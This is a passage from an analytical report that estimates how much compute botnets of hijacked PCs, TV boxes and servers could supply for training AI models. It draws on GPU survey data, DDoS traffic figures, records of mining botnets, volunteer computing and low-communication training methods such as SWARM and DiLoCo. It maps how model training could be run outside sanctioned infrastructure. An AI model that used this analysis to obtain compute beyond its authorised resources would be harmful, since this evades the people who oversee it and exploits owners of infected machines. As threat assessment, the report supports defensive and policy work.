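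The same check casts doubt on the 16 GB figure. The ten models on the January list that come only with 16 GB added up to 7.0%, while the memory figures gave 14.55%. Two other cards, with a combined share of about 4%, come in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions. Even if all of those were 16 GB versions, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points would remain, part of which may come from integrated graphics and unlisted models.

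These shares describe gamers, because the survey covers only computers with Steam on them. A botnet of ordinary PCs would have far fewer good graphics cards. The survey is also voluntary and gives percentages instead of numbers of machines, as tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* explains.

Sales figures give a rough estimate of how many PCs have a large graphics card. The market-research firms Jon Peddie Research and IDC counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards and 263 million PCs shipped in 2024, or about 13 cards for every 100 PCs. If 13% of all PCs had a card, and 40% of those cards had 12 GB or more, as in the November survey, about 5% of PCs would have a card with at least 12 GB. About 0.3% would have one with 24 GB. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Many of the cards replaced older ones, which makes the 13% too high, but that figure also leaves out graphics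 chips built into laptops, which makes it too low.

Servers with AI chips are rarer still, but a single server with eight H100s would add as much rated speed as 165,000 television boxes. An average speed per device is therefore almost meaningless for a botnet that includes even a few of these servers. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that hijacked cloud servers have helped make this year's attacks more intense, but most cloud servers have no graphics processor, and a server can send a great deal of traffic without one.

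### Different devices working together

Adding up rated speeds also assumes that very different machines can work together without losing speed. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among universities that want to share hardware. One site may have two Nvidia V100s with 32 GB each, another a single RTX 4090, and a third a bank of A100s. If each machine gets the same amount of work, the faster ones sit idle until the slowest finishes.

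Speeds within a botnet would differ much more. At rated speeds, a calculation that takes an RTX 5070 one second would take an RTX 4060 two seconds, an ordinary PC 77 seconds and a television box 21 minutes. Giving each device work in proportion to its speed would reduce the time faster devices spend waiting for slower ones, but a television box's share would be so small that including it might not be worthwhile.

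Software causes further losses. Luo and colleagues note that a program built for one version of Nvidia's software may fail on an older version. Older cards also lack some of the number formats newer ones use, and combining results in different formats can introduce errors that nobody notices until training fails. Even the universities, which have staff who can update their machines, find updating slow and error-prone.

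### Neural processors in new PCs and phones

Many new PCs and phones have a neural processor, a part of the chip designed for AI. Microsoft requires Copilot+ PCs to have 16 GB of memory and a neural processor that can do at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so on paper about 50 of these PCs equal one H100, compared with 1,200 ordinary PCs. Apple rates the neural processor in the A17 Pro, an iPhone chip from 2023, at 35 trillion operations a second.

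The gain for producing text is much smaller, because a neural processor has to read the parameters from the computer's main memory. Copilot+ PCs typically read about 120 to 136 GB a second, so they can produce at most 34 to 39 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter. That is more than twice the ordinary PC's limit, but the improvement comes from faster memory, which the main processor could also use. The neural processor uses less power, and it helps more with reading a long prompt, because it can process many tokens each time it reads the parameters.

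Neural processors are of little use for training so far. Manufacturers design them to run trained models in 8-bit or lower precision, while training usually needs at least 16-bit numbers for some steps. Each manufacturer also has its own software for them. Neural processors could eventually make PC botnets much more useful for inference as people replace their old computers. TV boxes built on older chips such as the RK3328 don't have one.

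### Home upload speeds

Upload speed matters more than download speed when devices work together, because most home connections are slower at sending data. Many fall well short of the 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s) that Epoch AI considers typical. The United States telecommunications regulator defines broadband as at least 100 Mbit/s for downloads but only 20 Mbit/s for uploads.

A hijacked device rarely gets the full speed of its connection. Other people and devices in the home share the link, and a cheap television box may rely on weak Wi-Fi. The botnet's operators may already be using the connection for other work. The Hacker News reports that more than 96% of the commands sent to devices in the Kimwolf botnet concerned proxy services. AI work that needed a lot of uploading would compete with those services for bandwidth.

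Two devices with fast connections may still be unable to exchange data. Luo and colleagues point out that firewalls and shared internet addresses often block incoming connections, and that mobile devices frequently change address. They conclude that linking participants directly is unrealistic when their networks differ so much.

### An estimate from attack traffic

Attack traffic provides a way to estimate upload speed without speed tests. When a botnet floods a target, its devices send as much data as they can, and the company defending the target measures the total. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* covers an attack that reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbit/s), a record at the time. The attack lasted 35 seconds, according to Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*.

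Aisuru and Kimwolf, the botnets capable of attacks on this scale, had an estimated one to four million devices between them. Each device would have sent an average of about 31 Mbit/s if one million took part, 16 Mbit/s if two million did, and 8 Mbit/s if four million did. Cloudflare measured an earlier Aisuru attack, in the third quarter of 2025, at a peak of 29.7 Tbit/s. It also estimated Aisuru's size at one to four million devices, which gives almost the same range, 7 to 30 Mbit/s each.

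This calculation assumes that every device in the botnet took part, but the attack of November 23, 2025, which involved Kimwolf, came from only 450,000 addresses. If the 31.4 Tbit/s had come from that many devices, each would have sent 70 Mbit/s, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for a typical home. Dividing by the whole botnet therefore probably underestimates the average rate of the devices that were sending.

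The November attack, which used 450,000 addresses, would be a better basis for an estimate, but XLab gives its size only in packets, the small units in which data travels. It reached 2.3 billion packets a second, or about 5,100 from each address. XLab also describes a later attack that came close to 30 Tbit/s with 2.9 billion packets a second, so its packets averaged about 1,300 bytes. Each address in the November attack would have sent about 53 Mbit/s with packets that large, or about 4 Mbit/s with packets of 100 bytes. Attackers use both sizes, so either rate is possible.

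The average may also hide large differences between devices. Ten thousand hijacked servers with connections of 1,000 Mbit/s could send 10 Tbit/s, almost a third of the record attack. The other two million devices would then have needed to send only about 11 Mbit/s each. Reports of hijacked cloud servers make it a serious possibility that the simple average overstates the upload speed of a typical television box.

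Another assumption is that the devices sent all the traffic themselves. In some attacks, they send small requests that make other servers send much larger replies to the victim, so the victim receives more data than the botnet uploaded. That probably had little effect here, because Security Affairs describes Aisuru's attacks as direct floods. The measured traffic may also understate what the devices sent, because overloaded networks can drop some of it before anyone measures it.

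Finally, devices that reach a given speed for 35 seconds may not sustain it for a day. Security Affairs reports that outgoing attacks of more than 1 Tbit/s from infected home equipment have disrupted broadband services, and that very high packet rates have made parts of providers' routers fail. Internet providers share capacity among customers, assuming that few will upload at full speed at once. If thousands of devices on one provider's network tried to do so for weeks, each would probably get less than its short-term maximum.

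Longer attacks have involved much less traffic. In August 2026, Cloudflare recorded a 49.7-hour attack by a botnet based on Mirai. On each of the four busiest days that month, Cloudflare blocked just over three petabytes (three million GB) from such botnets, an average of about 0.3 Tbit/s, or about 1% of the record attack's peak. This is weak evidence of a limit, because operators may have had no reason to send more, but nobody has shown that a botnet can sustain 30 Tbit/s for long.

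For a large botnet of household devices, about 10 to 20 Mbit/s per device is a reasonable working range, though gaming PCs on fast fibre connections could be much faster. At 16 Mbit/s, sending one set of gradients for a billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes about 17 minutes.

A slow connection limits fast devices more than slow ones. At rated speed, a television box does about 3,000 operations in the time it takes to upload one bit at 16 Mbit/s, while an RTX 5070 on the same connection does almost four million. An H100 does only about 275 in the time it takes to send one bit to a neighbouring chip. The gaming PCs that could add the most computing power to a botnet would therefore spend the most time waiting, unless the work needed very little communication.

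## Work obtained from mining botnets and volunteer computing

Cryptocurrency mining and volunteer computing are better evidence of how much computation hijacked devices could supply than estimates based on a botnet's size, because their servers recorded the work that scattered machines finished. In 2007, for example, several security researchers claimed that Storm, a botnet of Windows PCs, was more powerful than the world's best supercomputers. They had multiplied a guess at the number of PCs by a guess at the hardware in each, and nobody had seen Storm do a large calculation.

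### The Storm supercomputer

The comparison of botnets with supercomputers began with *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online* (Gutmann, 2007), posted to a cryptography mailing list on August 31, 2007. Gutmann took existing estimates that the Storm botnet contained one to ten million PCs and assumed that each matched the typical machine in Valve's survey of gamers, with a single-core processor of about 2.8 GHz and 1 GB of memory. BlueGene/L, then the top-ranked supercomputer, had 128,000 processor cores and 32 terabytes of memory. At the low estimate, Storm would have had about eight times as many cores and 30 times as much memory.

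*Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* (Gaudin, 2007) reported bolder claims. Matt Sergeant of the e-mail security company MessageLabs said that two million of Storm's machines would outperform the 500 best supercomputers combined, and he suspected that the botnet had as many as 50 million. Adam Swidler of Postini, another security company, estimated one or two million but was still sure that Storm had more theoretical capacity than the supercomputer BlueGene/L. Gaudin added that nobody could give a detailed comparison because nobody knew how many computers Storm had or how powerful they were.

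The arithmetic was correct if the counts were accurate. A 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 peaks at 5.6 billion 64-bit floating-point operations a second, the precision used to rank supercomputers. A million of them would reach 5.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 15 times BlueGene/L's peak, and about 65,000 would match it.

But Storm may never have had 65,000 machines online at once. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, searched Storm's network every 30 minutes from December 2007 to early February 2008 and found between 5,000 and 40,000 machines online. At the speed Gutmann assumed for each PC, 40,000 PCs would have had about 60% of BlueGene/L's peak performance.

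Storm could have been larger in the summer, and some of its machines still used Overnet, an older file-sharing network. Holz and colleagues found 45,000 to 80,000 participants online at once in Overnet, but these included ordinary file sharers. Overnet's participants used almost 1.8 million internet addresses in October 2007, so someone counting addresses could easily have concluded that the botnet had millions of machines. The security company Damballa counted 230,000 active Storm machines in 24 hours, according to Dark Reading's *What makes three of today's largest botnets tick, what they're after*. Those machines would have had a higher combined peak speed than BlueGene/L if they had all been online at once, but they probably weren't.

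Adding up peak speeds was misleading however many machines Storm had. When Gutmann wondered how Storm would score on Linpack, the supercomputer benchmark, Kletnieks (2007), in *Re*, replied that it would probably do poorly. Linpack solves one large system of equations, so the processors have to keep exchanging results. Supercomputer builders buy special networking equipment for this because even gigabit connections are too slow. Gutmann later agreed that real supercomputers would probably win the usual benchmarks, according to ABC News' *The Internet's Public Enemy Number One*, but he still thought Storm was far ahead in total processors, memory and network bandwidth.

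The computing power once attributed to the Storm botnet is small by current standards. A million Pentium 4s have a combined 32-bit peak of about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the same as eleven H100s at 16 bits.

### What mining botnets produced

Mining is the largest calculation that botnets are known to have done. A miner puts a number into a block of transaction data, calculates a hash (a short code derived from the data) and checks whether the hash falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner tries another number. The hash rate is the number of attempts per second. An ordinary PC mining Bitcoin in the early 2010s calculated a few million hashes per second (MH/s).

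Most miners join a pool, which gives each machine different numbers to try and divides the rewards according to the work each one does. Machines prove their work by sending in near misses, which are far more common than winning results. A pool's records therefore measure finished work, so they already reflect all the losses from slow processors and machines that were switched off.

In *Botcoin* (2014), Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues used such records and Bitcoin's public ledger to trace ten mining botnets. The botnets earned more than 4,000 bitcoins in two years, but together they never produced more than 0.4% of a day's new bitcoins.

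BMControl, the botnet with the most useful records, had about 16,000 machines online each day. Researchers estimated that each machine averaged 3.75 MH/s, about 80% of the 4.6 MH/s they measured on a standard desktop, so the whole botnet did the work of about 13,000 desktops. The machine count is the weak part of this estimate. The researchers took it from a visitor counter on the web page where bots fetched their settings, and they read the counter after BMControl had stopped mining Bitcoin, so the count and the hash rate are from different times.

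A pool operator gave the researchers figures for another botnet, Redem, which connected from more than 100,000 addresses and peaked at over 100,000 MH/s, or about 1 MH/s per address. The security company Symantec got roughly the same speed from an average computer's main processor in 2011. A typical machine in Redem may still have run at a different speed, because some machines probably used several addresses and a few with good graphics cards could have done much of the hashing.

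Published estimates of 62,500 machines in the FeodalCash botnet and 12,500 in Fareit can't be used to work out how much each machine produced, because they were calculated by dividing each botnet's hash rate by an assumed 4 MH/s per machine.

Multiplying a botnet's size by the speed of one PC can give a poor estimate of how much computing the botnet does, as it did for ZeroAccess. Symantec measured 1.5 MH/s on an old computer in its laboratory and calculated what 1.9 million bots could earn if each ran at that speed all day. Together they would have reached 2.85 million MH/s. The one ZeroAccess payment account that Huang's team could follow peaked at just under 20,000 MH/s, less than 1% of that. ZeroAccess probably had other accounts, and its operators used many of the bots for advertising fraud instead of mining.

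PCs soon became useless for mining Bitcoin because other miners bought chips designed only for that purpose. The slides for *Botcoin* show one ordinary processor earning $0.20 a day early in the period and $0.002 a day later. Criminals moved to Monero, a currency better suited to home computers because mining it also depends on memory. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) traced more than 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation to malware.

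### Half a million machines with the output of a much smaller botnet

Smominru was one of the largest Monero-mining botnets. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reported in early 2018 that the botnet had more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, probably mostly servers, and earned about 24 Monero a day.

Those earnings allow a rough estimate of the hash rate. Monero miners worldwide were receiving about 4,000 new coins a day, so Smominru was doing about 0.6% of the mining. The worldwide rate was between half a billion and a billion hashes a second, so Smominru was computing about 3 to 6 million hashes a second, or 6 to 11 for each infected machine. A typical desktop could compute 100 to 200. On these figures, more than half a million infected machines did as much mining as 15,000 to 60,000 desktops could.

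Some of the difference probably comes from how the machines were counted. Proofpoint and its partners counted machines that contacted domains they had taken over, and some of those may have been off most of the time or not mining. The machines were also weak. *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) used the operators' own records from August 2019 and found that most of the infected machines were small servers with one to four cores. Only a little over 200 of the 90,000 had more than eight. Servers also run their normal workloads, which leaves less of the processor for mining.

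A later report, Sophos (2019), supports the idea that many of the 526,000 machines contributed little. It put the same botnet, which it calls MyKings, at about 45,000 machines mining 5 Monero a day. Miners worldwide were then receiving only about 1,500 new coins a day, so the botnet's share of new coins had roughly halved while its reported size had fallen by more than 90%. The comparison is loose because Monero's mining method had changed in the meantime.

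| Botnet | Period | Combined hash rate | Machines counted | Hash rate per machine | Ordinary PC at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redem (Bitcoin) | 2011–2012 | Over 100,000 MH/s at peak | Over 100,000 addresses | About 1 MH/s | About 1 MH/s |
| BMControl (Bitcoin) | 2013 | About 60,000 MH/s | 16,000 online per day | 3.75 MH/s | 4.6 MH/s |
| Smominru (Monero) | Early 2018 | 3–6 million hashes a second, estimated from earnings | 526,000 infected | 6–11 hashes a second | 100–200 hashes a second |

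The output per machine depends heavily on which machines the count includes. Bondnet, a botnet of servers active in 2017, had broken into more than 15,000 machines, but only about 2,000 reported to its operator each day, according to *The Bondnet Army* (Goldberg, 2020). Those 2,000 had 12,000 cores in total. If each server matched the ordinary six-core PC in the previous section, a generous assumption for servers of that age, their combined peak would equal 1.6 H100s. Goldberg thinks the operator chose servers over household devices, which are easier to attack, because mining needs processing power.

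Infected PCs can also be weaker than an ordinary new PC. Retadup, a mining botnet with 850,000 infections, averaged 2.94 cores per machine, and most of its victims used Windows 7, according to Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup*.

More recently, Akamai described shutting down a mining operation that ran at 3.3 million hashes a second. If the operation was mining Monero, it did the work of perhaps 550 to 1,650 recent desktops, each of which can run Monero's current algorithm at roughly 2,000 to 6,000 hashes a second. Together, that many ordinary PCs have about the peak speed of one H100.

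### Why mining is the favourable case

A hash rate can't be converted directly into FLOP/s. Bitcoin hashing adds whole numbers and rearranges bits, while AI models mostly multiply large tables of decimal numbers. A Bitcoin chip can therefore have a very high hash rate and be unable to run a language model. Monero mining speed depends largely on how fast a processor can read scattered data in memory, so it is also a poor guide to how fast the processor multiplies.

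A safer method is to work out how many ordinary PCs would produce the same hash rate, and then use those PCs' speed on AI work. This method can also mislead, because a machine with a graphics card may be very fast at mining one currency and no faster than other PCs at mining another. But it accounts for time spent switched off and competition from the owner's programs, both of which would also affect AI work.

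Mining also avoids most of the problems that AI work would face on the same machines. Every attempt is independent, so a fast PC never has to wait for a slow one. Bitcoin mining needs only a few kilobytes of memory. Monero's 2018 method needed about 2 MB for each task running at once, and its current method needs about 2 GB to run at full speed. The pool sends each machine a short task description and gets a short answer back, whereas one set of gradients for a billion-parameter model takes up 2 GB.

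Losing machines also does little damage to a mining botnet. After Proofpoint's partners took over some of Smominru's domains and the mining pool banned its payment account, the operators opened a new account and mined at about two-thirds of the old rate. The botnet lost only the missing machines' output, whereas in a shared training run the remaining machines might have had to stop and reload the model.

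Mining requires almost no communication, but it still loses work when results arrive late, because results for an old block are worthless once the pool moves on to a new one. Huang's team found that 34% of the results from the Fareit botnet were too late to count. A desktop they tested on the same kind of pool lost 24%, and a processor about four times as fast lost 14%. These losses are unusually high because that pool changed its work very often.

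### What volunteers supplied

Volunteer computing gives a much higher figure. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, attracted huge numbers of new participants early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Epoch AI puts its 2020 peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined. That equals the rated speed of about 2,460 H100s, or five times the rated speed of ten million television boxes.

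Folding@home's way of counting operations roughly doubles its total. Graphics cards can do some complicated operations in one step that take an ordinary processor several steps, and the project counts each of these as several operations. Without this adjustment, the peak would be about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The total is also partly an estimate, because the project calculates it from the number of devices that recently returned work and a typical speed for each type of device.

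Almost all of the speed came from graphics cards. In a later and more cautious estimate, the project's scientists counted about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak. They credited each card with 3.53 trillion operations a second, using the project's generous counting method, and each core with 12.7 billion. By these figures, each card was nearly 280 times as fast as a core, and the cards supplied about 94% of the roughly 10^18 FLOP/s total.

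Epoch AI converts the 2020 peak into a training run:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 100 days ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is similar to the compute used for GPT-4 or Llama 3, but the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 240 times as much if growth has stayed on trend. The conversion is also optimistic. Folding@home didn't sustain that speed for long, because participation later fell well below its peak. Each volunteer's machine could also work on its own piece of a simulation for hours without communicating with the others, whereas machines training one model would have to exchange updates.

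Epoch AI also uses Bitcoin as a reference, which gives a far larger result. It values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This estimate helps in judging how much hardware people might buy for a decentralized network. It has little bearing on botnets because their operators have to use whatever devices people already own, whereas Bitcoin miners bought specialized machines and pay for the electricity.

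### How often volunteers' machines were available

Some of the best data on availability comes from SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life. Its volunteers used BOINC, a program that runs scientific calculations on home computers. In 2006, David Anderson and Gilles Fedak published measurements of about 330,000 of these machines. On average, a machine was on 81% of the time. BOINC could compute for 84% of that time, because many owners set it to pause while they were using the computer. When it was computing, it got about 90% of the processor. Multiplied together, these figures mean a machine supplied about 61% of what it would have supplied running the project's work nonstop.

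SETI@home got less than that in useful results. It usually sent the same job to at least two computers and compared the answers, because some machines made errors and some volunteers cheated to climb the rankings. If every job ran exactly twice, the useful share would fall to about 30%. An operator who couldn't trust the results from hijacked devices would also have to repeat work or accept errors.

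The machines also stopped often. A later set of records, from about 230,000 SETI@home computers between 2007 and 2009, contained about 102 million periods of availability totaling roughly 57,800 years, so the average period lasted about five hours. A job that saves its progress can survive these interruptions, but a group of 100 such machines would lose one about every three minutes.

Volunteers' machines should generally supply more computation than the same number of hijacked ones. Many volunteers left their computers on for the purpose, and some bought graphics cards to do more work. Companies also lent servers to Folding@home during the pandemic. Owners installed the right drivers and fixed machines that stopped returning results. People who don't know that their devices are infected do none of this, and they may restart or replace a computer that has become slow.

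This makes volunteer computing an upper reference for output per device, but not for the total output of a botnet, which can have more machines. Suppose 13% of ordinary PCs have a separate graphics card, as sales figures suggested, and 27% are online at once, as in Torpig. A botnet would then need about 8 million PCs to have 280,000 cards available at the same time. Today's cards are several times faster than those of 2020, so a smaller botnet could match Folding@home's speed. A botnet of television boxes has no such cards.

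## Experiments in training over slow and unreliable connections

Machines that train one model together have to keep combining their updates, unlike machines that mine cryptocurrency or run Folding@home. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to do this while sending hundreds of times less data, and a home connection is now fast enough for training small models. The main limit for household devices is memory, because the methods that communicate least need a full copy of the model on every machine. Splitting the model across machines avoids this but requires faster connections than most homes have.

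Nearly all the experiments ran on data-centre processors, and most had no more than 16 participants. Applying their results to household devices therefore takes some extra calculation.

### Why data parallelism fails at home speeds

Epoch AI's estimate that ordinary data parallelism would need 5,000 years of communication for DeepSeek V3 comes from two short calculations:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 8 days per update

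14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates

The factor of two is there because each participant sends its own gradients and receives the combined ones. Epoch AI also turned the calculation round to find the largest model that home connections could synchronize in ten minutes:

60 Mbit/s × 600 seconds ÷ 2 ÷ 32 bits ≈ 600 million parameters

At 16 Mbit/s, a more likely speed for a hijacked device, the limit would be about 150 million parameters.

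Ten minutes of communication per update also makes training very slow. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 11 billion tokens for a model with 550 million parameters. With batches of half a million tokens, training would require 22,000 updates, and communication alone would take five months.

Adding devices doesn't shorten the gradient exchange, because each device has to send and receive a full set of gradients however many others there are. Doubling the number of devices halves the computation each one does per batch, but this barely speeds up training once communication takes up most of the time.

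### Splitting the model among unreliable machines

In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues tested a way to train on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment. SWARM is a form of pipeline parallelism, so each machine holds only a few of the model's layers. A machine runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to a machine with the next layers. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the chain of machines.

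An ordinary training pipeline stops when one of its machines disconnects. In SWARM, several machines hold each group of layers, and any of them can do that group's work. When a machine finishes a batch, it sends the result to a randomly chosen machine that holds the next group, with faster machines more likely to be chosen. If that machine has disconnected, the sender picks another. Petals, a system for running trained models on scattered machines, also reroutes work around failures.

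Random routing can't help if one group loses so many machines that the others have to wait for it. SWARM therefore moves machines from the least busy group to the busiest, where they download that group's layers. The machines in each group also have to average their gradients with one another before every update, so SWARM still uses data parallelism, but only for the few layers each group holds.

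Pipelines suit slow connections better as models get bigger. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law because multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations but involves only about n² numbers. A language model's width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Doubling the width doubles the data that machines pass along for each token but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so the machines spend more of their time computing and less waiting.

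The main experiment ran for about four weeks on 400 Nvidia T4 graphics processors, which together have the rated speed of about 26 H100s. The model had 1.01 billion parameters but reused them across layers, so each token took about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. The test was easier than training a real model of that size because one set of gradients took up about 2 GB instead of 26 GB.

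The machines had connections of less than 200 Mbit/s, but the ideal for a T4 was 318 Mbit/s for uploads and 398 Mbit/s for downloads. That upload speed is about five times what Epoch AI considers typical for a home, and 20 times the 16 Mbit/s estimated for a hijacked device. If training speed fell in proportion to upload speed, a T4 uploading at 16 Mbit/s would do about a twentieth of the work it could do on an ideal connection.

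SWARM is still good evidence that hundreds of processors can train one model together while some join and leave. But cloud machines of this kind are all alike and usually run for hours or days at a time with nobody else using them.

### Communicating once every 500 steps

The other approach is to let each machine train on its own for longer. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each participant has a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each copy, or replica, goes through several hundred ordinary training steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. In the outer step, the participants work out how far their parameters have moved since the last exchange, average those changes, and use the average to update a shared model. Everyone then downloads the updated model and starts again.

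The outer step also uses momentum, carrying over part of the previous updates' direction. Simple averaging without momentum worked poorly in the tests.

The main test used eight participants to train a model with 150 million parameters. They exchanged updates once every 500 steps, communicating 500 times less than in ordinary data parallelism. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computing and data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so a lower figure is better.

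Training one copy for eight times as many steps did better than either, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. The same amount of computation therefore produces a somewhat better model when one machine does it in sequence than when eight share it.

Douillard and colleagues also found that exchanging updates every 1,000 steps made perplexity only 2.9% higher than exchanging them every 50. The participants normally started from a model already trained conventionally for 24,000 steps, but starting from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1. The method also worked well when participants joined or left during training.

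Each participant in these tests represented a group of well-connected processors, such as a small data centre. The models had 60 million to 400 million parameters, which was small even in 2023.

### Smaller and smoother updates

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent, but the connection is idle for hundreds of steps and then carries a whole model at once while the processors wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments and synchronized one at a time. The participants kept training while a fragment was in transit, and they sent each value in 4 bits. Epoch AI puts the combined saving at about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism. This is less than the original DiLoCo's 500-fold saving, probably because the participants exchanged updates about every 30 steps instead of every 500.

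If devices keep training during an exchange, the update is already out of date when it arrives. Luo and colleagues note that large models lose accuracy quickly once the delay exceeds a few steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes experiments that copied this part of Streaming DiLoCo without dividing the model into fragments. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and updates could arrive five steps late. Training broke down after about 900 steps in one run and about 500 in another.

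The same researchers found that the overlap saved hardly any time on the slow connections they cared about. The longest recommended delay is five steps, so the method can hide only the communication that fits within the time five training steps take. Sending an update for a model of that size over a home connection takes much longer. At 16 Mbit/s and two bytes per parameter, it would take 25 minutes.

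Compression helps more. Rounding each value in an update from 16 bits to 4 cuts the upload time by three quarters, to about six minutes in this example. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) reports tests of such rounding on a model with 2 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the model's error on new text rose by only 0.09%. It rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit, which made the model useless.

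Other methods can reduce the data sent further than rounding alone. Participants can send only the largest changes, or a random selection. Each participant records what it left out and adds it to later updates, so that the information isn't permanently lost. According to Epoch AI, CocktailSGD combined such techniques to fine-tune models with up to 20 billion parameters. Other researchers have experimented with 1-bit updates, but nobody has yet shown that they work at a large scale.

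Epoch AI estimated how much further these techniques could scale training, using INTELLECT-1, which used DiLoCo with 8-bit updates, as the baseline. Moving to 4 bits would halve the data sent, and sending only a quarter of the values would cut it by another factor of four. The same connections could then handle a model eight times as large. A model that size would normally be trained on eight times as much text, so the training run would use about 64 times as much computation. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and some of the techniques may not work well together.

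### What extra replicas cost

DiLoCo works less well as the number of replicas grows. The original experiments tested up to 64 replicas, and each new one brought its own data and computing power, so adding replicas should have made the model much better. Perplexity improved from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight, but only to 14.96 with 64, even though 64 replicas used eight times as much computation as eight.

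Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the penalty more directly in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They divided the same total amount of text among one, two, four or eight replicas, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table gives the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting new text, for each number of replicas.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 2 replicas | DiLoCo, 4 replicas | DiLoCo, 8 replicas | Extra loss with 8 replicas |
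|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 | 3.1% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.1% |

DiLoCo's penalty relative to data parallelism shrinks as the model grows. With two replicas, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues predicted that it would also do better with larger models, and it did in runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

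An extra 1% of loss sounds small, but reducing loss takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so the run needs about 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much:

10,000 ≈ 8^4.43, and 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

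Epoch AI calls this estimate naive. Its 10,000 replicas are 1,250 times the most that Charles and colleagues tested, and about 156 times the most in the original DiLoCo experiments.

The estimate is also probably too low for the small models that household devices could train. The losses in the table allow a rough check. Going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters takes about 3.4 times as much computation and lowers the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, making up the 1.1% penalty at 2.4 billion parameters would take about 1.3 times as much computation. For the 90-million-parameter model, the factor is about 1.8. Extrapolated to 10,000 replicas, the factors rise to about 3 for the larger model and 14 for the smaller one.

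Small models also need too little training text to divide among many replicas. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 550 million parameters trains on 11 billion tokens. Splitting these among 10,000 replicas gives each one 1.1 million tokens, or about 540 passages of the length that Charles and colleagues used. Even at one passage per step, a replica would finish after about 540 steps and would have exchanged updates only 18 times. A model can train on more text than the 20-token rule suggests, but each extra token helps less. Ten thousand replicas make more sense for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but no household device can hold a model that large.

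### Machines that fail or fall behind

In the original DiLoCo, every participant waits for the slowest one at each exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. Each participant, called a learner, keeps training while it sends fragments of its model to a central program. The program can update a fragment once a single learner has reported, but it usually waits briefly to include others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.

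The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulated a data centre with 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so that a chip failed somewhere in the system about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for a version of ordinary data parallelism that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The resulting models, with 5 billion parameters, had nearly the same average scores on tests of language ability, 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 for data parallelism.

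Household computers stop far more often than data-centre chips. Computers running SETI@home were available for an average of about five hours at a time. At that rate, around 700 of them would produce as many interruptions as the 1.2 million chips in Google's simulation. Each interruption would do less damage, since losing one chip in the simulation disabled a whole group of neighbouring chips. But a botnet of any useful size would have many more than 700 machines.

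A learner that has been away for too long must copy the model and its optimizer's running averages from another learner, which is about three values per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, at two bytes per value, the copy would take 50 minutes to upload at 16 Mbit/s. The machine supplying the copy must upload it over its own slow connection, so a network with many newcomers would use much of its upload capacity to send them copies.

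Participants that come and go on a regular schedule are easier to use. The Decoupled DiLoCo team imitated a day-and-night cycle in which the number of learners rose from four to 16 and fell again. Half of the computation took place while the extra learners were present. The run took 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for data parallelism. The 62% figure is almost exactly what the added computing power would allow if none of it went to waste.

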